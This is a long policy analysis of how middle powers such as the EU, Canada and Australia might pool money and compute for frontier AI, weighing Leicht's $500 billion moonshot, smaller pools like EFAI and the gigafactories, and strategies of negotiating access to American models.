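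Governments would oversee the laboratory, and appointed managers would run it without consulting them on every decision. The memo recommends this independence because the search for consensus has slowed earlier international projects. It leaves the budget, the sites and the division of votes for the founders to decide. That is understandable in a short memo, but such negotiations usually get stuck on those points.

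Unlike an American company, the laboratory would combine many small exploratory projects with a few large training runs, and it would put more effort into making models reliable. The authors think hospitals, banks and similar customers want to control their AI tools and trust the results before they use them widely, and that existing developers have not met this demand. Members would also share the cost of data that experts have labelled by hand, which is harder to get than text from the internet.

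To staff the laboratory, the partnership would try to bring researchers home. The proposal counts 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, though that figure includes people who left for American companies long ago.

They do not think the partnership has to match American spending, and they point out that China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, their summary for general readers on an OECD website, adds that members may get more value from reliability, reasoning and ethical behaviour than from matching every frontier benchmark.

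### Leicht's coalition and company

Leicht's case depends on two conditions: frontier models must give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and the United States must be too unpredictable for its allies to rely on. A country then needs a frontier model of its own, however expensive. Otherwise, it can manage with imported models, models that trail the frontier, or a better deal with Washington. Leicht had long doubted that both conditions would be met, but wrote in June that the evidence increasingly pointed to the worst case.

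Shortly afterwards, while Fable 5 was still offline, he explained to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, why a lead of a few months could be decisive. As research and manufacturing speed up, a company that is always a few months ahead gets its test results earlier and can use them to improve its next product sooner. Often, though, such a lead hardly matters, for example when an American model discovers a useful material a few months before a European one but any factory needs two years to make something from it.

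The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Europeans could still buy better and cheaper goods. Leicht agreed that this might be fine economically for some time, but he worried about relative power. If a country depends heavily on American AI and the United States needs hardly anything in return, that country will struggle to refuse when Washington wants land, a military base or a natural resource. This worry is why he would spend so much on a project that may never make a profit. It is also the most speculative part of the case, since it requires a lead of a few months to keep compounding for years.

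No single middle power could pay for the project, and Leicht expects the United States to apply pressure on trade and security that none could resist alone. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Europe has money and industry but lacks a frontier laboratory and the compute to train a frontier model. Canada has researchers, and Canada and Australia both have room for data centres. Britain would add a great deal, as would Japan and South Korea because of their place in the chip supply chain, but he doubts that these three would risk their relations with Washington. They could join at any time, but might have to pay more if they joined late. Other countries could buy guaranteed access one level below the members', without full voting rights.

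The coalition would own a laboratory structured like a private company. Leicht wants its leaders to have a record of choosing good research directions and building large organisations, and he would copy the structure of the American developers because no other is known to work. The company would buy roughly half of the existing AI sector in the member countries, including teams from firms such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere. It would not keep these firms' structures or brands, because he thinks the best researchers regard the firms as failures and would not join a continuation of them.

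Each government would appoint a "project czar", a domestic politician or official of roughly ministerial rank with an expert staff. Governments would deal with the company only through the czars, who would warn its managers when a plan was politically impossible and warn ministers when their demands were slowing the work. Abecassis and colleagues also want independent managers, but Leicht's proposal is more specific about who would protect them. Leicht offers members shares in the company and some of the offices and data centres, whereas Airbus gave each country a fixed part of the work.

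He calls the shares an Airbus model. The treasuries would carry the early risk and own the laboratory in return, and could later sell part of it to private investors. Limits on early withdrawal would also give members a reason to stay. The comparison with Airbus is loose because shares in an AI laboratory, unlike launch aid, pay only if the company as a whole becomes valuable, so the treasuries would risk more.

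### The $500 billion

Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. His items are:

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Supercomputers and rented compute until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI firms | 25 |
| Energy, grid improvements and power generation | 13 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
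| Measures to keep voters' support | 80 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

The total is right, then, although some of the items in it are less certain. Leicht warns that his compute figures could be far off and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude.

For compute, the largest item, he assumes the project needs as much as one major American laboratory currently has scheduled. He translates this into about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, using five to six gigawatts of power. The cost is between $92,000 and $100,000 per chip, including the data centre. This includes a premium because the project would be an inexperienced builder entering a crowded market. The project would have few users at first, so it would need less compute for inference than an American company, but perhaps more for research.

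The $25 billion for early compute is meant to let researchers start on the first day. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster, and at that price $25 billion would rent a similar cluster for 20 months.

The staff budget has four parts: $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, and $10 billion to compensate recruits for the shares they give up by leaving American companies. These add up to $62.5 billion, a little under his $65 billion. The amount for senior researchers looks too high. At the $5 million to $8 million a year he proposes to pay them, 150 people would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. The technical staff would get an average of $3.3 million a year each, because the project would have to pay in cash what American firms pay in stock.

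The $13 billion energy budget looks too low. Grid improvements and new generation take up $10 billion, which leaves $3 billion for running costs. Data centres using 5.5 gigawatts around the clock consume about 48 terawatt-hours a year, so $3 billion would pay for only one year of electricity at about $62 per megawatt-hour. That might be enough if most of the chips arrive near the end of the four years.

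None of this changes the total much. A 10 per cent error in the price of chips and data centres would change it by more than the cost of buying half of the coalition's AI industry. The budget has no reserve for overruns and nothing for expert-labelled data, which Abecassis and colleagues consider the most expensive kind. It also stops after four years, although Leicht expects governments to keep subsidising the laboratory for the foreseeable future.

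The $80 billion for voters is larger than the payroll, which is unusual for a research project. Leicht openly describes it as a package of bribes. It would pay for protection against higher electricity bills, cheaper power for industry, compensation for regions with data centres, and dividends for people the project harms. He thinks the amount is modest compared with what governments spent during Covid and the energy crisis, and some of them were considering similar measures anyway. Most proposals in this field leave out the cost of winning public consent, and Leicht's is more believable for including it.

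Money would not be enough if Washington cut off the supply of chips, so he adds a plan to withhold supplies that American chipmakers need. If everything went well, he would expect a rudimentary model within months of the first data centres opening and perhaps a frontier model within two years of the launch.

### Whether a partial success is worth having

Abecassis and colleagues expect the necessary infrastructure to cost tens of billions of dollars, while Leicht expects hundreds of billions. The estimates differ partly because the Blueprint's $20.6 billion for 2028, a projection from past trends, is the price of one leading cluster. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that a leading laboratory may build several in a year. In their notes, they also mention much higher forecasts, including one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that a single cluster will cost hundreds of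 billions by 2028. They give Stargate's announced scale as more than $100 billion a year, which is not far from Leicht's average of $125 billion. Leicht's total is closer to what the leaders are planning.

The two sides also disagree about whether better ideas can replace spending. Abecassis and colleagues hope for better algorithms, and think that adding more compute may stop being the best way forward. Leicht considers that a long shot, and counts LawZero, Bengio's own research organisation, among such long shots. If a better method exists, he expects a developer with more chips and researchers to find it first. He also thinks the well-known low cost figures for Chinese models are misleading, because they cover only the final training run. Abecassis and colleagues partly concede the point about money, writing that keeping up with a moving frontier will probably take significantly more investment.

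They disagree most sharply over what happens if the laboratory falls short. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a laboratory that never reached the frontier would bring researchers home, produce good datasets, strengthen domestic companies and teach governments to use AI well. Ben Harack, one of the memo's main writers, makes a similar point in *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project*, an interview with his department, Oxford DPIR. He expects members to keep a stronger AI industry even if the partnership dissolves. He thinks the project makes sense under uncertainty because it protects its members if AI transforms the world and improves their industries if it doesn't.

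That reasoning leaves out the case in which AI does transform the world and the laboratory is still a year behind. The side benefits would remain, but the members would still face the dangers that led them to start the project. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that only models that can compete at the frontier would reduce the risks of dependency and weakness.

Leicht's whole position rests on the argument that a fast follower is a bad investment whether or not the United States keeps selling access to its best models. If the United States withholds them and they matter enormously, the follower can no longer study them or use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. It then falls further behind, when even second place would not have been good enough. If the best models stay on sale, importing them is much cheaper than building worse ones. Leicht told 80,000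 Hours that a follower that did all its own research would just be a slower frontier laboratory with almost the same bill.

Reed suggested that Washington might welcome a follower that published its models, since the best open model would then no longer be Chinese. Leicht doubted it because, if the follower stayed four months behind, every dangerous American capability would reach the whole world four months later, and American companies would have only that long to charge for exclusive products.

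His argument is convincing at the two extremes but weaker for intermediate cases, such as the cut-off of June 2026. If a future cut-off lasted a year and models six months behind the frontier could still handle most tasks, a domestic follower would be quite useful, but so would an open-weight model that the country had already downloaded for free. A publicly funded follower is worth its cost only if developers stop publishing good open models, or if governments cannot trust the ones they publish. Abecassis and colleagues predict roughly this in their argument about national security. That argument supports a half measure better than their list of side benefits does, because governments could get most of those benefits without attempting the frontier.

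Leicht does see some value in followers. They weaken American bargaining power a little, and they let companies adapt a model to confidential data without showing anyone how. He thinks governments should encourage them through ordinary economic policy rather than a large common project.

### What Leicht thinks should happen

*The Moonshot* departs somewhat from Leicht's earlier position. In February 2026, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The same month, Leicht warned in *Import Imperatives* that countries that insisted on building their own models would waste time and money on a part of the industry with low margins and room for few winners. He recommended a variety of import deals, with domestic models below the frontier as a reserve.

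He had not really changed his mind by June. He ends the essay by predicting that no cabinet will agree to spend $500 billion this way and that middle powers will go back to negotiating access, though he admits to some unease about leaving their fate to others. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he was "not sold" on starting the project now. He still preferred an arrangement in which the United States builds the models and its allies contribute what they are good at. He also called the Fable episode a red herring in the debate over access.

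He would change his mind if both the United States rejected or obstructed access deals, for instance by restricting chips even for data centres in allied countries, and governments became willing to pay. He was pessimistic about the timing. A six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the price, because chips would be scarcer, the leaders further ahead and Washington more alert. He expected that by the time governments had agreed on $600 billion, the project would need $1 trillion.

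In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj responded to the essay by arguing that middle powers had never seriously tried to pool their bargaining power either, and should do so to win access. Leicht has since moved further towards cooperation with American companies. His later essay "Alliance Engine" proposes combining Europe's industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. In October the critic Cristina Caffarra (2026) attacked that essay in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*. She thinks the proposal would leave Europe more captive than before.

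Leicht gave his estimate about six months ago, so by his own rule the price should now be around $600 billion. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presented the new European laboratory, EFAI, as a historic initiative. It will start work in the second quarter of 2027 with just over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, which is well under half a per cent of even Leicht's original figure. By his standard EFAI is not an attempt at the frontier, but Abecassis and colleagues could still count it as a useful beginning.

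## The case for smaller pools

Governments have so far shared much less than Leicht's half a trillion dollars, mostly in the form of supercomputer time, research grants and subsidies for data centres. This is partly because of their budgets, but there is also an argument that countries should share only the parts of AI development that are too expensive to do alone, and do the rest at home. A smaller pool can start before anyone approves hundreds of billions of dollars, and its members find out fairly cheaply whether they can work together.

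### The Public AI Company

Tan and colleagues made a detailed proposal along these lines in August 2025. They argue that middle powers already spend a good deal on AI and get little for it. Sweden, Singapore and Spain have each funded a national language model (GPT-SW3, SEA-LION and Salamandra), but Tan and colleagues believe hardly anyone uses such models. The laboratories behind them often have very powerful supercomputers, but they lack risk capital and people who know how to turn a model into a product, and they worry about copyright lawsuits. Spending $30 million on a public model, or $500 million on a public data centre, does not make a country a competitor to the leading American and Chinese developers.

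The Public AI Company would link these national efforts without dissolving them. Each country would nominate at least one participant, which could be a private firm such as Mistral or Cohere, a public laboratory such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center or Japan's RIKEN, or a regional group. The participants would work together on pre-training, the long first stage of training, and share compute, expertise, a brand and a single interface for customers' software.

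Each country would then finish the model at home. Tan and colleagues call the national companies "flag carriers", after airlines such as Iberia, Japan Airlines and SAS, which own and fly the aircraft that Airbus builds. A Spanish, a Japanese and a Nordic AI company would likewise each take the common model and put it through post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and suits it to a purpose. They would adapt it to local languages and data, run it in local data centres, and deal with their own citizens and politicians. A flag carrier could operate as a public utility, with privileged access to public data and compute in return for serving everyone.

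This would give every minister something to show at home and keep sensitive data in the country. But if Leicht is right that developers now use far more compute on experiments and on refining a model than on its final training run, a pool that shares only pre-training covers only a minor part of the cost, and twenty flag carriers would each have to pay for the rest. The obvious remedy is to share most of the post-training as well, since coding and mathematics hardly differ from one country to the next, and leave the flag carriers only the local work. The proposal allows for this, since the division of labour is expected to change as the members' abilities develop.

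They would start with four laboratories instead of twenty, and would not begin by training a frontier model. By their estimate a leading model costs about $2 billion, and the world already has enough decent open ones. The company should therefore first find users for existing models, perhaps with a public project such as Switzerland's as its launch partner. Leicht would instead buy chips and hire famous researchers straight away. Looking for customers before spending billions is sensible if public models have failed because nobody wants them, but if they have failed because the leaders are pulling away, a year spent looking makes the eventual attempt more expensive.

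Starting small makes Tan and colleagues' other rules more believable: no permanent national quotas and a planned shutdown after failure. Four laboratories that mostly use existing machines would have fewer defenders than a project with a factory in every member state. The flag carriers could also survive a shutdown, because they would still have their staff and local data and could switch to another open model.

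Tan and colleagues have not settled the consortium's legal form. They mention a merger like Airbus, a cooperative like the early Visa, and a federation that leaves its members a lot of autonomy. They also want the consortium to act as fast as a single laboratory, which would be difficult for a federation. Whatever its form, they think it should stop foreign companies from buying up the results of public support. Their example is Silo, a Finnish AI firm that used Finnish and EU supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it.

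### Apertus as a working example

Part of the scheme already exists. In September 2025, two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open model in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data and methods along with the weights, so anyone can examine how they made it. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit from the same circle as *Airbus for AI*, offers Apertus to the public through a single website, running it on machines lent by public and private partners in several countries.

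Apertus shows that countries can share the hosting of a model without a treaty or a new international organisation. If one partner withdraws its machines, the others can take over the work, at least while traffic is light. But lent machines will not be enough for a service with tens of millions of users, so the partners would then have to agree on a budget.

The Swiss example also leaves out the hardest part of the Public AI Company, which is getting a group of governments to decide what to train, on whose machines and at whose expense. Swiss institutions trained Apertus on a Swiss supercomputer, so they didn't face that problem. Apertus was also well behind the best closed models when it came out. Someone who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could have used Apertus to translate a letter, but it would have been little help in finding flaws in a bank's software.

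### CERN for AI and the AI factories

European institutions began with a different model, CERN. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, proposed a "CERN for AI", a public-private institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. CERN is an attractive model because its members have spent seventy years sharing machines that none of them would build alone. *Frontier AI initiative*, a later CFG note, reports that CERN has 24 member countries and researchers of more than 100 nationalities. It suggests that mixed-nationality teams make it easier to move money and compute to the best projects, because no team is defending one country's share.

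CERN, however, has no customers, and its discoveries do not lose most of their value within a year. Tan and colleagues group the CERN proposals with Europe's research consortia, which they rate well for public value and sovereignty but not for competing with frontier laboratories. They think these consortia have the wrong incentives for making products and too little access to capital. They would prefer one product strategy to twenty research agendas sharing a fixed budget.

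The European Commission liked the comparison with CERN but put most of its effort into computers. Through EuroHPC, the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputing, it and the member states pay for AI factories, which are supercomputing centres with staff who help start-ups, smaller companies and public bodies use them. The EU pays part of the cost of each machine, and in return users from across the Union get a share of its computing time. There are now 19 AI factories, from Finland to Spain. The one at the LUMI site in Finland will get a new €387.8 million machine in 2027, according to Rißka's *LUMI AI Factory*. AMD is supplying the processors.

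The AI factories are the most solid example of European pooling, since the machines exist and people use them. But 19 centres serving many small users do not amount to a laboratory. In April 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) opened a call for proposals to improve coordination among the AI factories and their smaller outposts, called antennas, which suggests that the network was not yet well coordinated.

A competition announced two months earlier is meant to concentrate computing time. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), a single winner will get to train a model of at least 400 billion parameters on EuroHPC machines. The organisers hope it can outperform the world's best systems. Size is a poor target because a bigger model is not necessarily better, but giving one team a large block of time is closer to what frontier developers do than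 giving every team a little.

### The gigafactories

The gigafactories, a central part of the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), are meant to provide compute on a larger scale. Each site should have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips and about four times the power of the data centres now in the network, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), an Associated Press report. Seven of them would more than double the EU's current public capacity.

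Companies showed a lot of interest in 2025, and the Commission raised the number of sites to seven. Progress since then has been slow. The EU adopted the legal framework, Regulation 2026/150, in early 2026, and on 30 July the Commission "finally" opened the call for bids, as Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* put it. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) reports that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest sites. No gigafactory exists yet. The Commission wants the infrastructure to be working by mid-2028, which would be more than three years after the action plan (Andrei Stan, 2026, *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*).

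The funding is also less certain than the headlines suggested. Of the reported €30 billion, €20 billion was private investment that the Commission hoped to attract, and the €10 billion of public money included matching funds from member states. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, put the amount actually committed at only about €1 billion, and it is unclear who will pay the rest. The target itself is reasonable. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the Commission's estimate that each site needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so seven would cost at least €28 billion to €35 billion.

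Private consortia will build and run the sites on a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", according to the tender. Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, describes the public contribution as guaranteed demand for the consortia's services. Such demand could be useful, since Airbus owed much to early orders from state-owned airlines. But it also means that the governments are sharing the subsidy more than the computers. A consortium that has to make a profit will sell its capacity to whoever pays, so a joint laboratory may have to bid against banks and car manufacturers for chips that its own governments helped to buy.

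Having seven sites is politically useful because several governments can host one, just as several countries make parts of an Airbus. But a developer training one very large model would get more out of a single site with 700,000 chips than out of seven with 100,000 each. The location of the chips matters much less to many medium-sized users. The design therefore suits a policy of spreading AI through the economy better than a policy of reaching the frontier.

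Europe has spread its research money in a similar way. RAISE, a virtual institute for the use of AI in science, is a distributed network with €107 million, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. Krempl (2026) reported in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive* that 19 member states started a programme worth more than €10 billion in September 2026. The programme is ten times the size of EFAI, but it aims to get AI into European industry.

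With so many schemes, it is hard even to track where the money goes. Open Future (2026) complains that the EU now makes its most important decisions about AI through funding programmes and partnerships, which are much harder for outsiders to scrutinise than legislation. This matters for pooling because each parliament will want to know what its country got for its contribution.

### EFAI

EFAI is the first of these European schemes to combine public compute, private money and a common laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission at a summit in Paris on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's communiqué, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an open, non-profit research laboratory for projects that take too long for venture capital and need too much compute and engineering for a university. Telecompaper expects EFAI to start operating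 in the second quarter of 2027.

The project seems to have grown out of an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission, which CFG calls the European Frontier AI Initiative, though "Frontier" has since become "Future". CFG expected that initiative to start in the first quarter of 2026 as the best-funded non-profit AI effort in the world. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that in February the organisers still had not decided on the funding, location or leadership. The laboratory will therefore open about a year late. CFG estimated that the cost of developing a frontier model was growing 3.5 times a year, which would make the delay expensive.

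Press reports on EFAI's budget gave different numbers, which fit together as follows:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than €1 billion | The total to start the laboratory |
| €800 million | Initial commitment from private partners over five years, or €160 million a year on average |
| 100 million GPU hours a year | Time on public computers, which the participating countries plan to provide for five years |

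Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) led with the private €800 million, while Telecompaper led with the total of at least €1 billion, which includes it. If the remaining €200 million or more were the value of the computing time, 500 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip) over five years would come to about 40 cents an hour, far less than it normally costs to rent a leading AI chip. Either the computing time comes on top of the €1 billion or the partners have valued it well below market rates. In either case, the compute could be worth as much as the cash. It is still a modest amount for a laboratory with frontier ambitions, since one gigafactory of 100,000 chips could deliver a year's allocation in six weeks.

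The compute is also the less certain part, because the countries are only "planning" to provide it. The legal body is unfinished too. The founders want to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that lets several EU member states own and run a project together, and the Commission has promised to speed up its approval.

EFAI's private partners include AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. An American chipmaker is a slightly odd founder for a laboratory for "sovereign" research, and AMD also bought Silo. AMD has a good commercial reason to take part, since it would like more researchers to write software for its chips instead of Nvidia's. Airbus also benefited from its American suppliers, but AMD's money does not protect EFAI from an American export order.

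Telecompaper describes EFAI as a laboratory for frontier AI models. The communiqué describes the work under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models", and the stated aims are scientific breakthroughs, new start-ups and keeping talented researchers in Europe. The plans Bertuzzi reported in February included world models, which predict how an environment will change, and physical AI, such as software for robots. They also included reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and AI agents, on which the leading developers already spend a great deal. EFAI seems to be betting mainly on what comes after today's chatbots rather than on improving them.

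That is a sensible choice for a small laboratory, which has a better chance in a field where the leaders have not yet spent tens of billions. Open science should also help with recruitment, because many academics want to publish. But it also lets American and Chinese companies read every result, and they have more chips to exploit it with. CFG had wanted the initiative to do security-sensitive research in-house and protect it against espionage. EFAI will find it hard to do that while being an open laboratory, unless it keeps some projects separate.

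OpenAI also began as a non-profit, in 2015, with pledges of about $1 billion, and later took private investment because its research needed much more compute. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in a 2021 interview quoted by Tan and colleagues that the company had first tried to get public funding and found no interest. Public funders are interested in EFAI, but it too will need more money for compute if one of its projects succeeds, since a promising method has to be tried at full scale and €160 million a year will not pay for that. According to CFG, the plan is to hand successful projects to private investors. Some of those investors are likely to be American, and a start-up bought by one would leave the pool as Silo left Finland.

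### Partners outside the EU

All seven EFAI founders are EU members, although CFG had hoped for Canadian, Swiss and British participation. Canada would be the most natural addition, as it has researchers and energy and shares their worry about depending on the United States. It signed a memorandum of understanding on AI with the EU in December 2025. Such agreements help officials and scientists work together, but they do not create a common budget or give either side a right to use the other's computers.

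Companies have moved closer together than governments have. In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere and the German developer Aleph Alpha agreed to join forces. Both sell mainly to businesses and public authorities that want control over their data, so they had been paying separately for similar work. Schwarz, the retail group behind Schwarz Digits, had already invested in Aleph Alpha. A commercial deal like this avoids years of negotiation over sites and votes, but it gives the Canadian and German governments no guaranteed access to anything. The shareholders can also sell to an American buyer later unless a government stops them.

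Germany's innovation agency has also been willing to spend money abroad. In July, SPRIND (2026) chose ten teams for a €125 million competition to build laboratories that can compete with the United States and China over the coming decade. Four of the teams come from outside the EU, two from Britain and two from Switzerland. Each team can win up to €26.5 million, but the budget would cover that amount for fewer than five of them, so most will drop out or receive less. The agency is doing roughly the reverse of a joint laboratory, paying for ten approaches to see which ones work rather than putting everything into one. It can stop funding a bad idea quickly, which Seabright thought governments usually fail to do. But even a winner would need far more money afterwards.

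Some proposals include the Gulf states, which have capital and cheap energy but fewer researchers. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2025 to invest in a very large data centre campus in France. Similar investment could fill part of the gap in the gigafactory budget, but it would do less for independence. Gulf investors would expect a say in who uses the machines they paid for, and data centres in the Gulf depend on American export licences for their chips. A European laboratory that trained its models in Abu Dhabi would need continued goodwill from both the Emirati and American governments.

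### Sharing only what needs scale

In September 2026 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that middle powers should pool only what needs scale and keep deployment national. Under this idea, called modular sovereignty, a country can decide for each layer of AI whether to share it, buy it or run it at home. This resembles the split between joint pre-training and flag carriers, but does not require everyone to join one company.

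Countries could get most of the savings from pooling by sharing only the training of a model. Suppose that training a good model costs €2 billion a year, and that adapting and running it costs each country another €100 million. Ten countries working separately would pay €2.1 billion each. If they shared only the training, each would pay €300 million. Even if they also shared deployment and halved its cost, each would still pay €250 million. Sharing deployment would therefore save them little more, and it would have ten governments arguing about medical records and police data.

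How much control a country keeps depends on what it shares. A finished model is easy to share safely because every member can hold a complete copy of the weights. A member that quarrels with the others still has a working model, although it will not get the next one. A data centre is in one place, under one government. In a shortage, the host can put its own users first regardless of the agreement, and the other members cannot remove their share of the facility. A modular pool should therefore promise its members copies of the models, not just time on the machines. Europe has so far done more or less the opposite. Its largest common investments are in data centres, and EFAI is the first sizeable attempt at a common laboratory.

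A modular pool also needs members that can do their own part. France or Germany could adapt and secure a model without much help. A small country might have to hire an American cloud company to do it, and would then control one layer of its AI but depend on that company for the next. The EU's five largest cloud providers were all American, according to a June 2026 Commission report quoted by ABC News.

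### Research and resilience without the frontier

The main objection to all these schemes is that they would not have replaced Fable 5. The same Commission report forecast that European businesses and public authorities would keep relying on American AI providers. The gigafactories would supply compute but no model, EFAI focuses mainly on approaches other than language models, and the Public AI Company would start with existing open models. Leicht would add that anything short of the frontier is a poor investment.

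Supporters of smaller pools can accept most of this. Hospitals, tax offices and companies don't need the best model for most of their work, so an open model kept in reserve could keep them running during an ordinary cut-off. But a downloaded copy would be of little use in an emergency without the hardware to run it, staff who know the model and some practice. Apertus and the AI factories provide some of each.

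The answer is much weaker for cybersecurity and defence. A country that defends its networks with a year-old model against attackers who have the current one is not resilient in any useful sense. The first American restrictions of June 2026 applied to this kind of capability. The frontier premium can therefore be low for most of the economy but very high for a few ministries. In that case, a small pool would protect most of the country's work but not the part its government cares about most.

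Some supporters see the small pool as a first step. EFAI could train people, settle its legal form and show that seven governments can agree on a director. A larger project could then grow from it, as Airbus grew from a single aircraft. But the larger project has to follow quite soon. The private money for EFAI is spread over five years, and at CFG's growth rate the cost of a frontier model would rise 150-fold between the first year and the fifth. Abecassis and colleagues project slower growth, a factor of six every two years, but the cost would still rise 36-fold over the same period. On a level budget, the laboratory would fall further behind the frontier every year, however well it spent the money.

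EFAI is easier to defend as a cheap bet. It costs so little compared with a full frontier project that it can be worth funding even with a far smaller chance of success. A good European laboratory could matter a great deal if robots or world models turn out to need new methods, and each member will have lost only a small sum if they don't. The members would lose much more only if their ministers relied on EFAI as insurance and stopped negotiating for access to the American models that their countries will still be using in 2027.

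## The case for staying with the leader and negotiating access

Middle powers will go on using American models for years whatever they build together, so some writers argue that they should put all their effort into getting access to those models on good terms and using them well. On this view, a rival project would annoy the supplier and occupy the few officials who understand the technology, possibly to produce a model that nobody at home would choose.

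### Adoption as the race to win

Leicht and Ball made the most optimistic version of the argument in February 2026. They wrote that middle powers were never going to win the race to build frontier models, so they are free to compete at adapting imported ones to their governments and economies. In their view, middle powers could even lead at this, because they have working bureaucracies, hospitals and factories for AI to transform. Ball has worked on AI policy at the White House, so the advice comes partly from the side that would export the models.

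This argument rests on the claim that users of a general-purpose technology often gain more from it than its makers do. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, argues that this may be true of AI too, because a model creates value only in combination with factories, skilled workers, expert knowledge and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. Suppose a system saves a German manufacturer €50 million a year. A single seller could charge nearly all of that. But if three companies offered similar systems that each cost €5 million to run, competition would push the price down towards €5 million, and the manufacturer would keep most of the saving. The adoption argument therefore holds only if several American developers keep competing and Washington lets them sell. If frontier AI tends towards natural monopoly, as Abecassis and colleagues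 believe, importers will keep much less.

A press release from the same month, Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, applies the argument to Britain and Canada, with automated farm work, more productive shipyards and personalised healthcare as examples. An open-weight model could probably do much of this. That makes adoption a safer strategy than it first appears, but it also weakens the case for making concessions to get the best models.

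A country that plans to adopt imported AI still needs to seek access actively. Leicht warned in *Import Imperatives* that governments which assume AI will be available everywhere may end up scrambling for it at the last minute, on the seller's coercive terms. Leicht and Ball also leave four large questions open. The first three are how a country can reform its public sector fast enough to benefit, which bottleneck in the AI economy it could occupy to protect its tax revenue, and how it can support citizens when income moves from wages to capital and from their country to the one that builds the models. The fourth is which contracts, technical arrangements and institutions could durably guarantee access to imported models. Without an answer to the fourth, a country could adopt AI quickly, reorganise its hospitals around imported models, and then be unable to buy them.

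### Alignment with one superpower

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), published by the British think tank Chatham House, treats close dependence as a legitimate choice. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries or hedge by mixing suppliers. Alignment means committing fully to the American or Chinese system in return for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. The aligned country gets advanced technology quickly, without the expense of developing it or the trouble of making several suppliers' products work together.

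The United Arab Emirates is the model case. According to Chatham House, it gave up on full technological independence and became the first international partner in the Stargate data centre project. It offered capital, energy and a useful location, and obtained American infrastructure and access to advanced models. Few democracies can offer so much money and electricity so quickly. Even this well-negotiated alignment did not exempt Emiratis from the order of June 2026.

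Chatham House acknowledges the drawbacks of aligning with a superpower. A junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change. It may have to adopt foreign standards and values, and it loses access to the rival bloc's technology and markets. The paper recommends "informed dependence", which means a written agreement on what each side owes the other and when either may suspend the arrangement. The country should also keep enough experts at home that it can test foreign systems and leave the arrangement if the terms get worse. It should ask for concessions when it aligns, presumably because it will have less to offer afterwards.

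Alignment makes most sense for countries with acute security threats, limited technical capacity or a close relationship with a superpower, which describes Estonia better than France. For countries that find full alignment unacceptable but cannot specialise alone, Chatham House recommends sharing, which it expects to give the EU some autonomy but never make it a frontier leader. The paper thus supports the smaller pools more than it opposes them.

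### Trading help for guaranteed access

In May 2026 Forethought proposed that allies of the United States demand more for their support. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and thinks the United States could then produce as much as 99 per cent of the world's output. But China might develop it first or win the industrial expansion that follows, so Forethought argues that the United States needs its allies' chips, equipment and diplomatic support. It says the allies should provide these now, while they are still valuable, and insist on the same commercial terms as American firms and comparable access for their armed forces. It advises middle powers against developing their own frontier models because catching up looks too hard.

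It suggests several ways to make the bargain last:

- Allies could build secure data centres for American developers in exchange for guaranteed access.
- They could invest very large sums in those developers after they go public, again in exchange for guarantees.
- They could use frontier AI so heavily that losing them as customers would hurt.

Heavy use of a developer's models may not give a country much bargaining power. If the country supplied 3 per cent of the developer's revenue while the models did a tenth of the country's office work, a cut-off would hurt both sides, but the country would be under far more pressure to settle.

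Middle powers also need a threat to bargain with. Forethought thinks the only credible one is to turn to China, if necessary by selling it chips and chipmaking equipment instead of supplying the United States, but acknowledges that this is well outside what politicians would now discuss. The threat also fits badly with the advice to support American foreign policy, since an ally that keeps preparing to change sides will struggle to earn trust. China may not be a willing supplier, either. Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its leading models, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*.

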